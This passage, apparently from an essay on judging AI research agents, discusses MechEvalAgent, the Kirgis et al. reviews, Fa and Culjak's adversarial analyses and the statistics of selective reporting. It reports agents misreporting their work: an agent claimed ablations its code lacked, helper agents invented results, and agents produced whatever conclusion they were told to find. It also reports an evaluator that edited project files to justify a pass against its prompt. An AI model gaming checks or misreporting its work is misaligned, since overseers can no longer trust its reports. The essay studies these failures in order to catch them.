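The agent had been more careful about the last position, where it reported "a mild rebound (possible recency)". The claim-splitting software turned the report's findings into three claims, none of which mentioned a rebound. The human checker still matched this finding to a recommendation to put key content at the beginning, and gave the software a perfect score on the example. Splitting a report can therefore remove the hedges that an evaluator needs to judge support. Overall, the software's claims agreed well with a person's (F1 of 0.89), but that check tested only the splitting, not whether the judge could tell if evidence supported a claim.

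Sometimes the numbers in a report are enough to raise doubts. Another agent tested whether models improve when they review their own answers, and concluded that this "strongly improves math" for GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 63% to 97% on 30 questions. But the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 83% on its first attempt, so GPT-4o's initial 63% looks suspiciously low. The marking code may have failed to read some of GPT-4o's first answers, in which case the gain came from clearer formatting. The agent also reported "modest gains" on questions that require several facts, but the rise from 43% to 53% was a difference of three questions out of 30.

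### Comparing the report with the code

An evaluator who has the code can check whether the agent did what it described. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) tried this in *MechEvalAgents* on research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. One agent claimed to have run ablations, experiments that disable a part of the model and measure the effect, but its code contained none.

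*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into MechEvalAgent, an evaluator built on Claude Code. It runs three sets of yes-or-no checks. The coherence checks compare the plan, code, results and conclusions. For reproducibility, an agent in a new session repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results. The remaining checks test whether the findings hold for new models or data. The researchers applied the checks to 20 projects by agents and 10 by people.

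In one project, an agent looked for the circuit, or group of internal parts, that a model uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. The right circuit alone should preserve most of the model's preference for the correct name. The parts the agent found preserved −4.2% of it, so they leaned slightly towards the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the results strongly supported its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered published work on this well-known circuit.

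In another project, disabling the circuit that an agent identified as important had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random parts. MechEvalAgent cited this figure, while the human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. Of the 30 projects, 23.3% failed the check for sufficient justification, and the most common consistency failure was a missing significance test.

The reruns revealed a different kind of problem. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun in a new session gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The correct figure was better than the reported one, so a failed reproduction doesn't necessarily mean the agent exaggerated. A conclusion can also be unsupported even when its figure is reproducible. Rerunning the nightly job during another backup could easily give 41 minutes again without making the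 code change any more likely to be the cause.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but the scoring rule may have inflated that figure. MechEvalAgent ran three times on each project, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any run. If an evaluator wrongly fails a sound project 10% of the time and its errors are independent, this rule raises the error rate to 27%.

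In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its prompt prohibited this, so the researchers restricted its access.

### How well judges agree with experts

Experts used the same checklists, reran the code, and took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of checks in each of the three sets. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for an evaluator that could read only the report, and for one that could read the code but not run it. Both restricted versions gave failing marks to too many projects. Some of the drop in agreement was inevitable, since an evaluator that can't run code has little basis for judging whether it runs.

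MechEvalAgent and experts agreed on 80% of checks, but on just under half of the failures that either one reported. Experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others, for a total of 138. The overall rate is higher because it also counts checks that both passed.

Many of the 51 may be real. Experts who read MechEvalAgent's assessments rated them above 4.7 out of 5, and in one case running the code showed that an expert was wrong to criticise an agent for switching to another model without a reason. The code switched only after the first model failed to load. The experts also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed, such as a figure that an agent presented as an average over several tasks but had taken from one.

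The three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them marked each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. That rate is needed to interpret how often a judge agrees with experts. In SciConBench, for example, the judge agreed with each doctor only about 69% of the time, but the doctors agreed with each other no more often. The 91% agreement in *EVIDENT* was about what an agent's screenshots showed, which is usually easier to settle than whether an experiment justifies a conclusion.

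### Two papers reviewed by the people who knew the question best

Checklists don't cover everything an expert would object to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the corresponding agent's paper as a conference submission. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

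One agent had to design an alarm to warn users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In his experience, the signals the agent tested don't work, so the agent was right about those but had no good basis for the general claim.

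The other agent studied whether changing a model's weights, the numbers set in training, could control traits such as cheerfulness. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, thought this measure was weak and potentially circular, because a model can pick up a vocabulary without acquiring the trait. Both reviewers also objected to the writing and the choice of experiments and found the work of limited interest, so both papers might have fallen short even if their conclusions had been better supported.

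The agents had received similar criticism from automated reviewers. One review pointed out that a null result from six hand-designed statistics couldn't show there was no advantage. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and rarely designed a stronger test. Narrowing a claim can make it supported, but the broad claim remained among the alarm paper's main contributions. Nguyen praised that paper's honesty about its limitations, while Africa found the other paper so hedged that he struggled to tell what the agent had done.

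The agents had their own model review the two papers, and it never recommended acceptance. Both papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so these results don't show that the model can recognise good work.

Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the final papers. Helper agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case. A reader who checked every number against the log would therefore have found little wrong with either paper, even though the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

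Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, including experiments too small to settle the question.

### Analyses that the report leaves out

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate, because the agent may have left out analyses that gave a different answer. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, demonstrated this with a US health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and another to find no link. Both agents could decide whom to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

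Each agent delivered what it was told to find. The table converts both results to the change in a depression score for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood:

| Instruction | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The numbers are compatible, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The first estimate lies inside the second interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that the first one found, and it wouldn't support a claim that there is no link. Fa and Culjak still demonstrate that a reader who saw only one of the reports couldn't tell that the agent had been looking for that answer.

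When an agent leaves out failed attempts, readers can overestimate how strongly its reported result supports the conclusion. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability of a real effect from 0.2 to 0.8. Now suppose the agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports one that came out positive. It would get at least one positive result 64% of the time if there were no real effect, and almost always if there were. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 0.28. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the ratio usually falls less than this, but the reader can't estimate how much less without knowing how many analyses the agent ran.

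Fa and Culjak want agents to submit each claim with their best attempt to refute it. They also propose that journals require code that reviewers can run, and that reviewers use agents to try to refute the main result. They would treat a finding as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. Scientists have long known that they should attack their own conclusions, but doing it properly took time they could spend on another paper. Fa and Culjak argue that this excuse no longer holds, because an agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can produce refutations just as easily.

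### What attempts at refutation cost

That argument works best for reanalysing existing data. The agents in FIRE-Bench cost between $0.15 and $0.84 per task on average, so a few more analyses would be cheap. New experiments vary widely in the effort they take. The team with the slow program can time both versions again in under an hour and a half, but finding out whether vitamin D prevents depression takes a clinical trial.

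Fa and Culjak recognise this limit in POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis. POPPER combines the results in a way that controls the overall rate of false positives, and it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs in a fraction of the time. But it only analyses existing databases. In one error, an agent found a significant link between genetic variants and a gene's activity in one type of blood cell, and took it as evidence about how the gene is regulated.

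Requiring an agent to try to refute its own conclusions can also backfire. If the agent chooses the tests, it can pick ones that its claim is sure to pass. If it runs 20 independent tests of a true claim, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A weak test can also end a promising line of work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. An evaluator should therefore ask the agent to state, before each test, which result would change its conclusion and how likely the test is to detect a real fault.

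It is also unclear how often agents select favourable results when nobody tells them to. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, 7 of the 12 collaborators they surveyed expected the agents to do this. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results.

Agents have an advantage over human researchers here because they naturally record the whole research process, including the detours, as Bai, Holtzman and Tan point out. A complete log therefore shows the analyses that an agent ran but left out of its report, though it doesn't show other runs. Someone who runs an agent ten times on data with no real effect, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time, has a 40% chance of getting at least one positive report, and can submit it with a log that shows nothing wrong. An evaluator needs to know how many times the agent ran and to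 see the logs from every run.
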